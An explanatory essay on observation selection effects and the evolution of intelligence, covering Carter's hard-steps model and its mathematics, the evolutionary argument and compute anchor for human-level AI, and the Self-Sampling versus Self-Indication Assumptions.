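# Observation selection effects and the difficulty of evolving intelligence

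## Why having evolved says little about how likely it was

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. LessWrong's *Observation selection effect*, an entry on an online forum about reasoning, illustrates selection effects in general with a telephone poll. The poll reaches only people with telephones, so in a place where only the rich own one, it overestimates average wealth. With an observation selection effect, the filter is the observer's own existence. Cosmologists and philosophers of probability have long argued about these effects, which also matter in biology because they bear on how likely evolution was to produce a species as intelligent as ours.

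Suppose that human-level intelligence arises on 1 in 10 of the planets that have life. Every species that wonders about the odds will find that evolution on its own planet produced intelligence. If the figure is instead 1 in 10^1000, such species will be far rarer, but each of them will still find the same thing. Our own evolution is therefore little evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve, because we would have observed a success whatever the odds were.

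Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, named two extreme cases. In Non-hard Intelligence, many workable designs for intelligence exist, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours. Evolution finds these designs easily, so most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck and succeeds on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. The two cases are useful to compare because the odds differ so much, yet in both, evolved observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet.

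If luck was involved, it could have come at almost any point in the history. Shulman and Bostrom mention the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems and humans themselves, as well as the layout of the Solar System and the laws of physics. *Observer selection effects*, a text on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adds a moon that steadies the planet and a giant neighbouring planet that deflects comets. Every intelligent species might have a similar set of conditions in its past and be tempted to think them normal.

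The selection effect has its full force only if the universe has enough planets that observers would probably evolve somewhere even if the odds on each planet were tiny. The observable universe holds roughly 10^22 to 10^24 stars. If nothing existed beyond it, odds of 1 in 10^1000 per planet would almost certainly mean no observers anywhere, so the existence of any observers would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence. Many cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite, or finite but enormously larger than the observable part, though this has not been established.

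### The evolutionary argument for AI

The effect matters because people have drawn conclusions from our having evolved, most prominently about artificial intelligence. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) reasoned that technology and biological evolution face much the same design problem, since both have to search among possibilities with finite time and resources. Anything found in nature should therefore not be too difficult for our technology to build. He compared this to flight, where birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly before there were aeroplanes.

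Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the reasoning into two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do it, then we can too before long, by which he meant within centuries. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, while engineers have both.

Shulman and Bostrom split the second premise into smaller steps, which makes it easier to see where the trouble is. In slightly reworded form:

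1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

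Premise 1 is as secure as anything in biology, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. The selection effect challenges premise 2, because the fact that evolution produced intelligence doesn't show that it could do so without much luck. Observers on a lucky planet have just as much direct evidence that evolution produced intelligence as observers on a typical one.

Moravec's comparison with flight also fails here, because observers need not descend from flying animals to ask how hard flight is to evolve. If flight were wildly improbable, most civilisations would see no flying animals, so our birds, bats and insects are evidence that flight is not so hard to evolve. But every civilisation must have intelligence in its past, however improbable that was, so our own past is little evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. The analogy still supports the weaker claim that intelligence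 is physically possible, since brains exist, and the selection effect does not undermine that claim.

Chalmers noted that a critic could say evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck. He answered by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck now has to deny premise 1. He thought the amended premise was still plausible. The amendment makes the argument's structure clearer, but it moves the unsupported claim into a premise that used to be beyond dispute. Fossils can show that humans descend from apes, but their existence alone cannot show that this happened without extraordinary luck. A process can be mechanical from start to finish and still have had one chance in 10^1000 of ending where it did.

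Premise 3 also has problems unrelated to selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it rests on optimism about engineers, and that this optimism has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone optimistic enough would not need the evolutionary argument. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, offer a reason to give the premise some weight. Whatever evolution can produce by blind variation has an upper limit on its difficulty, and people who plan and theorise should do better than that limit. Industrial societies have managed supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution. But the upper limit is informative only if we know how many attempts evolution needed, which brings us back to premise 2.

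### Putting a price on luck

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a more literal version of the argument. It replaces premise 3 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun the relevant stretch of natural selection using genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary a population of candidate designs, keep those that score best, and repeat. This version still relies on premise 2, but if that premise is wrong, the rerun would take more computation than expected.

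FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations in a computation (strictly, operations on numbers in the floating-point format that computers use for approximate arithmetic). FLOPS is the number performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^16 FLOPS for 100 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP.

The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed for human-level AI from all the neural computation performed over evolutionary history. The best-known version is in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI, a research organisation, explained in a 2022 guide to the draft, the anchor treats evolution as one large search that eventually found the human brain, and adds up the computation from the first neurons onward.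 Cotra's median is about 10^41 FLOP. That sum covers one planet. If the same process succeeds on only one planet in ten, anyone who reruns it should expect to need about ten attempts, so the anchor is too low by a factor of ten. At one in a million it is too low by a factor of a million, and at 1 in 10^1000 the correction is far larger than any estimate one could have started with. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point about their own figures. The correction applies only if the luck occurred in a part of the history that engineers would have to repeat. An improbable origin of life, for instance, would not change the estimate, because training an AI system doesn't require making a living cell first.

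### Earth's timeline

Which steps in the evolution of intelligence could have been lucky depends on what happened and when. Specialists disagree about many of the dates, sometimes by hundreds of millions of years, partly because fossils and molecular clocks measure different things. A fossil gives a minimum age for its lineage, which must have existed by then. Molecular clocks estimate ages from the genetic differences between living species and an assumed rate of change, and they often put the origin of a group well before its first fossil.

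| Event | Approximate date | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion years ago | Little dispute |
| Oceans | 4.4 to 3.8 billion years ago | Ancient zircon crystals hint at early water; rocks laid down under water are later and firmer evidence |
| Earliest evidence of life | 4.1 to 3.5 billion years ago | The oldest chemical traces are contentious; structures built by microbes near 3.5 billion have wide acceptance |
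| Oxygenic photosynthesis (the kind that releases oxygen) | By about 2.4 billion years ago, perhaps before 3 billion | Oxygen began to build up in the air around 2.4 billion years ago, but the process may be much older |
| Eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 2.5 to 1.6 billion years ago | Accepted fossils go back about 1.7 billion years; some molecular estimates are older |
| Animals | 800 to 575 million years ago | Molecular clocks favour the older end, fossils the younger |
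| Nervous systems | Less than 1 billion and at least 560 million years ago | Soft tissue rarely fossilises |
| Humans | About 300,000 years ago for *Homo sapiens* | The split from the chimpanzee lineage is older, at 6 million years or more |
| End of habitability | 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now | Models differ on how fast the Sun's brightening will overheat the planet or starve plants of carbon dioxide |

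The lower limit for nervous systems comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who cite an estimate of at least 560 million years for the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal that already had a primitive nervous system. (A last common ancestor is the most recent organism from which two lineages both descend.)

The final row is a forecast. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, take the range from models of the whole Earth system and apply it to the biosphere "or at least" to land plants, so some microbes might last longer. Counting from the early oceans, Earth's habitable window, the span during which it can support life, is about 5 to 6 billion years. Humans arrived late in the window, but roughly 1 billion years of it remain.

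### What can still count as evidence

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first makes it more probable than the second does. Bayes' theorem turns this into a rule for changing one's mind, which goes by the name of Bayesian updating:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence on hypothesis A ÷ probability of the evidence on hypothesis B)

This example is adapted from Shulman's slides. Hypothesis A is that 90% of planets with civilisations also have animals that navigate by sonar, and hypothesis B is that only 1% do. Someone who thinks the two equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1. Earth has bats and dolphins, an observation with a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.01 on B. The ratio is 90, so the odds become 90 to 1 and the probability of A rises from 50% to about 99%. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against A would apply the same factor of 90 but,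 because of the different starting odds, would end at about 11 to 1 against.

If we replace sonar with intelligence, the probability that a civilisation finds intelligence on its own planet is 1 under both Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the finding doesn't change the odds.

This second calculation treats our planet as a random draw from the planets that have civilisations, which is close to the Self-Sampling Assumption. A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives extra credence to hypotheses that imply more observers like us, so under it our existence does favour Non-hard Intelligence.

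Anyone who accepts the calculation needs evidence that a civilisation could have found to be otherwise. The date of our arrival qualifies, because observers could in principle appear early or late in a planet's habitable window. So do the gaps between the major transitions. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson used probability theory to work out what timing to expect if intelligence depends on one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary changes whose average waiting time is much longer than the planet stays habitable. Geology is also relevant to these dates, since a long delay might reflect either bad luck or a planet that was not yet fit for the next step.

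Other evidence comes from outside our own line of descent. Observers need intelligence to have evolved once, in their ancestors, but they don't need to share a planet with clever birds or octopuses. Biologists can therefore learn something from convergent evolution, the independent origin of similar traits in separate lineages. They can also watch microbes evolve in the laboratory, where the experimenter chooses what to look for before knowing whether it will appear. Astronomers can study other stars and their planets and look for other intelligent life. Engineers have built AI systems with a known amount of computation, measured in FLOP, using methods that did not depend on how lucky our ancestors were.

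## The hard-steps model and its mathematics

Humans appeared when the Sun was roughly halfway through its life as a steadily burning star. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that this date calls for an explanation, and that the best one is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars allow. His argument compares three lengths of time:

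- The intrinsic time is how long evolution would take, on average, to produce observers like us if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely.
- The actual time is how long it took on Earth, about 4 billion years.
- The Sun's lifetime is how long it burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion years.

Astronomers and geologists know the Sun's lifetime and the actual time fairly well. The intrinsic time is unknown because biologists don't understand evolution well enough to calculate it.

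The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is surprisingly close to the Sun's lifetime. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and stars burn slowly because gravity is weak, so Carter saw no reason for the two times to be similar. Evolution could have taken a thousandth of the Sun's lifetime.

He then asked how the intrinsic time might compare with the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, say 50 million years, observers would usually appear while their star was young. We appeared late, and Carter could think of no reason for such a long delay, so he rejected this case. If the intrinsic time were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the timing of our appearance would be unremarkable, but two unrelated quantities that could differ by many factors of ten would happen to match. Carter set this case aside in advance as an implausible coincidence.

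That left an intrinsic time much longer than the Sun's lifetime. On this view, time runs out on most planets before observers evolve. The few planets that do produce observers usually take a good part of the available time, because succeeding very early requires even more luck than succeeding at all. A long intrinsic time therefore explains why we arrived when we did. Carter called this "rather strong evidence", though he added that a probabilistic argument cannot be watertight.

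### Objections to Carter's argument

The argument does not require the Sun's future death to have influenced our past. The astronomer W. H. McCrea questioned this in the discussion printed with the paper, remarking that evolution almost seemed to have to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the Sun's eventual death had played no part in our development. A star's death affects only which planets ever have observers, and when. If stars burned for ever, a few civilisations would still arise as early as ours did, but most would arise much later, so a typical observer would look back on a far longer history.

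A more serious objection concerns the intermediate case, because Carter dismissed it before looking at the evidence. How much this matters depends on how widely we spread our initial beliefs about the intrinsic time. Suppose the habitable window is 5.5 billion years and observers arrive at 4.4 billion after a single improbable event. A log-uniform prior from 1 million to 10^26 years spreads belief evenly over twenty orders of magnitude, only about one of which lies within a factor of three of the window. Arrival at 4.4 billion years is about two-thirds as probable if the intrinsic time is in that intermediate range as if it is much longer, so the odds are about 25 to 1 in favour of a long intrinsic time. If the prior stops at 10^12 years instead, the odds drop to less than 3 to 1.

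Our date of arrival is good evidence against a very short intrinsic time, but it barely helps distinguish an intermediate time from a long one. That choice depends mostly on the prior. Someone who thinks evolution consists of a thousand modest steps averaging 4 million years each will expect it to take about 4 billion years almost every time. On that view no step needed any luck, and the match with the Sun's lifetime is a coincidence. Carter's reasoning gives grounds to doubt this view, since the steps could as easily have averaged 40,000 years, but doesn't rule it out.

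One can also deny that the two timescales are independent. If something about the Sun or the Earth set the pace of evolution, their match would not be a coincidence. The usual candidate is oxygen, which a later section discusses.

Carter's reasoning relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption. Anyone who uses the Self-Indication Assumption instead will start out strongly favoring short intrinsic times, because they lead to more observers. The next section compares the two rules.

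### Deriving the model

Carter also gave a simple mathematical account of how a long intrinsic time could arise. In his model, intelligence requires several steps, each with a constant chance of occurring per unit of time. He thought eyes had a high rate, since even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. He gave wings a lower rate, since only a few lineages evolved them and rudimentary wings are usually a burden. As far as he knew, freely turning wheels had never evolved.

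The model counts only hard steps and leaves out those that are nearly certain to happen in the time available. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on how much time is available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

Let T be the length of the habitable window, and let λ be the chance per billion years that a particular hard step occurs. Its average waiting time is then 1/λ. The chance that the step has occurred by time t is

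1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.

For a hard step, λt is always small, so the chance that the step has happened by time t grows linearly with t. If a planet needs only one hard step and completes it, the step is equally likely to have happened at any moment in the window.

With two hard steps, the chance that both have occurred by time t is about λ₁t × λ₂t, or λ₁λ₂t². If the later step cannot happen until the earlier one has, half of these cases have the wrong order, and the chance is λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps in a fixed order, the same reasoning gives

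chance of finishing by t ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

where n! is the number of orders in which n steps could occur. We only want to know about planets that succeed, so we divide by the chance of finishing by T, the end of the window:

chance of having finished by t, given success by T = (t/T)ⁿ

The rates and n! cancel, so the distribution of completion dates among successful planets depends only on n and T. When n is large, (t/T)ⁿ stays near zero for most of the window and then rises steeply, so planets that succeed with many hard steps mostly do so near the end.

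The dates of the individual steps follow from a similar argument. Given success, every set of dates in the right order is about equally likely, just as if someone had thrown n darts at random along a line of length T and numbered them from left to right. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces. To see that the pieces have the same average length, bend the line into a circle and mark the join as an extra point. There are now n + 1 random points on a circle, and no arc between them is special. Each piece therefore averages T/(n + 1), which means that

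average date of step r = T × r / (n + 1)

The last piece is the time between the final step and the end of the window, so the average time left over equals the average gap between steps.

These are averages, and individual planets differ a great deal. The full distribution for the date of step r, which Carter's 2007 paper sets out and Watson (2008) also derived, has the density

n! / ((r − 1)! (n − r)!) × t^(r − 1) × (T − t)^(n − r) / Tⁿ

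With four hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 1.1 billion years. But almost one gap in five is less than a quarter of that length, and about one in eight is more than twice as long. Uneven gaps are therefore weak evidence against the model.

### Why the difficulty of a step leaves no trace in its date

With no time limit, a harder step takes longer on average. But among steps completed within the habitable window, waiting times are distributed in much the same way regardless of difficulty. Making a step ten times harder makes success ten times rarer, but it reduces early and late successes by the same proportion.

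*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), an essay on why the space near us seems dead, illustrates this with a set of locks. A person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes on average ten times as long to open as the one before. The person succeeds in only about one attempt in 10,000. The question is how long each lock took in the successful attempts.

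| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The easy locks take about as long as they normally would. The two hardest locks each take about the same time, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about that much time is left over at the end. The three-dial lock, which normally takes about as long as the time limit, takes longer than the easy locks but less time than the two hardest.

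The result doesn't depend on the details. *Five Locks*, an online probability puzzle, gives someone who never tries the same combination twice half an hour to open the locks. Of 200 million simulated attempts, 162,767 succeeded. In those, the two hardest locks took 457 and 460 seconds on average, and about 458 seconds remained at the end.

The dates of evolutionary steps can suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Suppose that intelligence needs four hard steps, each with an average waiting time of ten times the window. About 4 planets in a million will evolve it in time. If each average waiting time is instead 10^250 times the window, fewer than 1 in 10^1000 will. Observers in both cases would find the same pattern of dates. Carter similarly noted that if the average wait for a single step were more than 10 billion times the Sun's lifetime, our level of advancement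 would be unique in our galaxy. So even if dates convinced us that Earth had been lucky, we couldn't use them to decide whether to multiply an estimate of evolution's computation by a thousand or by an astronomically larger number.

### Estimating the number of steps from the time left

In a window of 5.5 billion years with the present at 4.4 billion, 1.1 billion years are left. If the time left equals the average gap, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1.1, so n = 4.

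This estimate is loose, because it rests on a single date. The formula gives the chance of finishing by now as (4.4/5.5)ⁿ, or 0.8ⁿ:

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early or earlier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 13 | 5% |

Thirteen hard steps would make our arrival unusually early. Small numbers are harder to exclude, since even with one step, 20% of successful planets would have finished as late as we did or later. Our exact date is most probable with four or five steps, which tie, and about half as probable with one step or twelve. The time left therefore favours a handful of steps, but someone who began with a strong belief in one step, or in ten, has little reason to give it up.

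The estimated number of hard steps also depends on the length of the window. In 1983 Carter used the Sun's full 10 billion years, which put us near the middle, and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. He had expected a very large number, because the fossil record had given him the impression of a long series of improbable-looking advances. The placenta, for instance, had evolved on only one side of the Wallace Line, the boundary between Asian and Australian animals.

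He saw two possible explanations. The Earth might become uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun's lifetime suggested, which would allow more steps. Or many of the landmarks in our history might have been unnecessary. He saw no obvious reason, for example, why egg-laying animals couldn't build a civilisation. In 1983 he preferred the second explanation. Later climate models supported a shorter habitable period, with about 1 billion years left out of 6 billion. On that basis, his 2007 paper estimated between four and eight steps. A later section compares the model with the actual dates of the major transitions.

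### Where the steps are likely to fall

The model can also give the probability that hard steps occurred in a particular part of our history. This matters for the evolution anchor because a lucky step between apes and humans has different implications for AI than a lucky origin of life.

Suppose there were five hard steps and that the fifth has only just happened. The other four then fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, like darts on a shorter line. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, which is 0.14% of the line. The chance that at least one of the four fell there is

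1 − (1 − 6/4400)⁴ ≈ 0.5%

The last 600 million years contain most of the known history of animals and make up about 14% of the line. The chance that at least one of the four fell there is

1 − (1 − 600/4400)⁴ ≈ 44%

One of the earlier steps could easily have occurred during the age of animals, but the chance that two or more did is only about 9%.

The fifth and final step is an exception because observers can't exist until it is complete. If the remaining changes are easy, observers will appear soon afterwards, so they will always find the final step in their recent past, however long the window is. This doesn't apply to the earlier steps. The model is thus compatible with one hard step since the chimpanzee split, perhaps language or some change in the brain, but makes two or more unlikely. Even with thirteen hard steps in total, the chance that one of the other twelve fell within the last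 6 million years is under 2%.

The model doesn't require a hard step in that period either. The last hard step might have been the origin of animals or of complex nervous systems, with an easy but slow path from there to humans.

### Changing the assumptions

Carter's original model assumed that the steps were independent and could occur in any order. Fixing the order makes success n! times less likely, as the derivation showed, but leaves the dates unchanged. The dates are also unchanged when only some steps need others to come first. Without a fixed order, though, knowing that a step came third doesn't tell us which step it was.

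Delays make more difference. Some changes may need a fixed amount of time, however lucky a planet is. We can subtract these delays from the window and spread the hard steps over the rest. If delays on Earth added up to 1 billion years, the window in the worked example would shrink from 5.5 to 4.5 billion years. The 1.1 billion years left would then suggest about three hard steps instead of four. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that a long series of easy steps has nearly the same effect, because the short and long waits average out.

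The rates might also change over time, for instance because there are more organisms in which a step could occur. Carter argued in 2007 that allowing for this was hardly worthwhile, given how widely the dates scatter anyway. That is reasonable if the rates drift by a modest factor, but not if a step was impossible until the planet changed, because the window for that step then opened late.

Evolution might also have had several routes to intelligence. If any one of a thousand different innovations would be enough, and each has an average wait of 1,000 billion years, the average wait for the first is only 1 billion. A step is therefore hard only if it was unlikely that any of the possible alternatives would occur. The placenta, for example, can be an unlikely invention without being a hard step, because other innovations might have taken its place.

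Whole routes can also differ in how many hard steps they need. If every hard step has a 1% chance of occurring within the window, a route with three steps succeeds about 200,000 times as often as a route with five, so almost all observers will have evolved by the shorter one. The steps along any single route still follow the same rule about dates. The number we try to infer from Earth's history is therefore the number on the route our ancestors took, and the number may differ on other planets.

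### Catastrophes and dead ends

The basic model also assumes that a step, once achieved, is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, dropped this assumption. They modelled evolution as a chain of states, one for each step completed, and calculated how the chain would progress over time on planets that eventually produce intelligence. They set the average waiting time for each step at a thousand times the planet's habitable lifetime. Without catastrophes, the steps were evenly spaced, as Carter had found.

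They then let catastrophes undo completed steps. In one version there were six hard steps, and a catastrophe could wipe out life until it had passed the third. If the window is 5.5 billion years, their highest rate is one catastrophe every 55 million years on average. Life must then get from its first step to its third between two catastrophes, and on nearly all planets it never does. On the planets where it does, these three steps come in quick succession, and the other three are spread over the remaining time. The resulting dates look much like those of a model with four hard steps, so someone who used the basic model would miss two of the six.

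A different version of the model made complex life more fragile than simple life, since a catastrophe could wipe out every large-brained lineage but spare other land vertebrates, or wipe out land vertebrates but spare the rest of complex life. The fourth, fifth and sixth steps were vulnerable to catastrophes, and each was three times as vulnerable as the one before. At intermediate catastrophe rates, the gaps between steps became shorter towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggested that this could explain why so much complexity has appeared in the last 500 million years.

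This weakens the conclusion about the chimpanzee split. If large-brained lineages tend to die out within a few million years, several hard steps could have occurred in quick succession in ours, because lineages that took longer would have gone extinct. The 0.5% figure holds only if hard steps can't be undone. But catastrophes also make success much rarer, by a factor of about 300 in the six-step example with fragile early life. If some planets can reach intelligence by a route that avoids the fragile stage, most observers will be on those planets.

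Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect. Suppose an easier change can take over the niche that a hard step needs, and life can't get out again. The hard step must then happen before the easier change, so on successful planets it happens quickly. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall offered the genetic code as a speculative example. Simpler codes might have been easier to reach from the available chemistry but have limited life to less complexity, in which case our code had to arise before one of them took over. If catastrophes clear away dead ends often enough without undoing the hard steps, the even spacing returns.

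Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall used the same model to test the neocatastrophism hypothesis, a rival explanation for our late arrival. It holds that intelligence isn't especially hard to evolve, but that catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from distant explosions) kept setting life back until they became less frequent. The researchers gave each of five steps an average wait of a tenth of the planet's habitable lifetime. Without catastrophes, about 97% of planets would produce intelligence in time. With catastrophes, the final steps come late, as they did on Earth, but any steps that the catastrophes can't affect come early.

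They argued that Earth's history doesn't fit this. Gamma-ray bursts would mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took well over a billion years to appear and complex animals took about another billion after that. The fossil record also doesn't show vertebrates repeatedly colonising the land or evolving large brains, with disaster cutting this short each time. This is a good argument against catastrophes from space as the main cause of the delay, but a much weaker one against causes that would also have held back life in the sea, such as a shortage of oxygen.

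## Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Carter's argument relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The main rival is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you give more credence to hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they imply.

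Shulman and Bostrom compare the two rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or contact anyone in another room. You know all this, and you are in one of the rooms.

Under SSA, you start out thinking heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone finds themselves in a room whichever way the coin fell. Suppose you then see that your number is between 1 and 10. You were certain to see such a number if the coin landed heads, but only 10 people in 1,000 would see one if it landed tails. The odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

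Under SIA, the odds before you see your number are 100 to 1 in favour of tails, because tails produces 100 times as many people who could be you. Learning that your number is between 1 and 10 then favours heads by a factor of 100, which returns the odds to even.

| Probability of heads | Before seeing the room number | After seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

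Both rules treat the room number the same way, but they differ on what you should believe before you see it, when all you know is that you exist.

The SSA answer also depends on the reference class. Someone who includes only people who have already seen a number between 1 and 10 will stay at 50%, because everyone in that class has seen one whichever way the coin fell. Neal (2006) showed algebraically, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, that the choice of class doesn't matter under SIA as long as the class includes everyone who might be you. Widening the class makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the people added, but people in your exact situation become a smaller share of the class by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

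### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

If the universe is large enough to contain observers under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, and the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA implies that our existence doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by up to that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that no ordinary evidence could outweigh this. Even if everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

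SSA can give the same result if the reference class is wide enough. Suppose the class includes every animal on every planet with life, and that animals are equally common under both hypotheses. The proportion of the class with human-level intelligence is then 10^1000 times smaller under Hard Intelligence, so finding yourself intelligent favours Non-hard by that factor. SSA leaves the odds unchanged only if the class excludes animals that never became intelligent. One reason to exclude them is that they cannot wonder how likely intelligence was to evolve. Researchers sometimes choose much narrower classes. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes a class limited to civilisations at our stage in galaxies that expanding life has not yet filled.

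If the reference class is intelligent beings, SSA still lets us learn from innovations that our existence did not require, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins. SIA changes the odds by the same factor, provided that echolocation doesn't affect how many observers there are. The two rules give different results for innovations among our own ancestors.

Even echolocation in bats can only show that the changes after their lineage split from ours were fairly easy. Bats inherited nerves, ears and much else from ancestors they share with us, and those features may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

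### Limits on how far SIA goes

SIA counts only observers in our situation, and we live on a planet that took more than 4 billion years to produce us. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would arise on young planets. The simplest model has a single step with a constant chance of occurring and an average wait of W. The proportion of planets on which the step happens at about time t is then proportional to

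(1/W) × e^(−t/W)

which is largest when W equals t. For a planet like ours, that means an average wait of about 4.4 billion years. If the average wait were ten times shorter, there would be about 800 times fewer planets on which intelligence arrived when it did on Earth. If it were a thousand times longer, there would be about 370 times fewer. SIA therefore favours the intermediate case that Carter had set aside as an implausible coincidence.

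Our evidence also includes the absence of visible aliens. If civilisations were common and spread between the stars, one might have settled Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore favours hypotheses under which many civilisations arise but few travel or reveal themselves. Shulman and Bostrom argue that even someone who initially gave only 0.1% credence to such hypotheses would end up preferring them to the view that intelligence is rare.

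Simulations might change the count further. Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that simulated brains could be conscious and that advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of them. If so, most observers with our experiences might live in simulations. Without SIA, we can reply that these assumptions may be false, but SIA can raise a small initial credence in them to near certainty because they imply so many observers like us.

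In that case, the number of observers depends mainly on how much of the universe's computing resources advanced civilisations control. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of these resources, there would be few additional observers if intelligence evolved more easily. SIA could then be compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but it would still count heavily against Hard Intelligence, under which most of the resources would go unclaimed. SIA would also more directly favour the view that AI is feasible, since advanced AI would make it easier to create large simulated populations.

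If you give any probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to 100%. Both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence would then imply infinitely many observers, so the ratio of the two numbers is undefined. We could compare the density of observers instead, but this needs an additional rule for measuring infinite populations. SSA needs such a rule too, because a random draw from an infinite class is not well defined without one.

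### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is another of Bostrom's thought experiments. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, which they consider equally likely. Under one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and under the other, a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion trillion times as likely as the other. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe and had only a one-in-a-billion chance of error, the philosopher would still put the odds at a million billion to one in favour of the larger.

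Most people think the philosopher is being unreasonable. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts SIA can dismiss Hard Intelligence without examining the fossil record.

One reply from defenders of SIA is that your existence is evidence like any other. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, an online essay, describes a coin toss that creates one person on heads and ten on tails. It argues that you are ten times likelier to be created if the coin lands tails. Shulman's slides compare this to a radio show that calls one random number on heads and 100 on tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. A critic can reply that the phone directory contains people whose phones did not ring, but it is less clear that there is a list of possible people waiting to exist.

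Another reply is that rejecting SIA has strange consequences too. The Doomsday Argument, for example, uses SSA to predict how long humanity will last. Suppose you are about the 60 billionth human, and you think it equally likely that there will be 100 billion humans in total or, if we colonise the galaxy, 100 trillion. Under SSA with all humans as the reference class, your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely if the total is 100 billion, so your credence in colonisation falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Neal considers this absurd, particularly because the result depends on which ancestors and descendants count as human. SIA cancels the effect because it gives the larger total 1,000 times as much weight for having 1,000 times as many people.

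SSA also favours solipsism, the view that you are the only observer. You are certain to be yourself if nobody else exists, but SSA gives you only a one-in-billions chance of being yourself if other people are real. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that this holds for almost any reference class. Anyone who rejects SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher therefore has to explain why this similar result isn't equally damaging to SSA.

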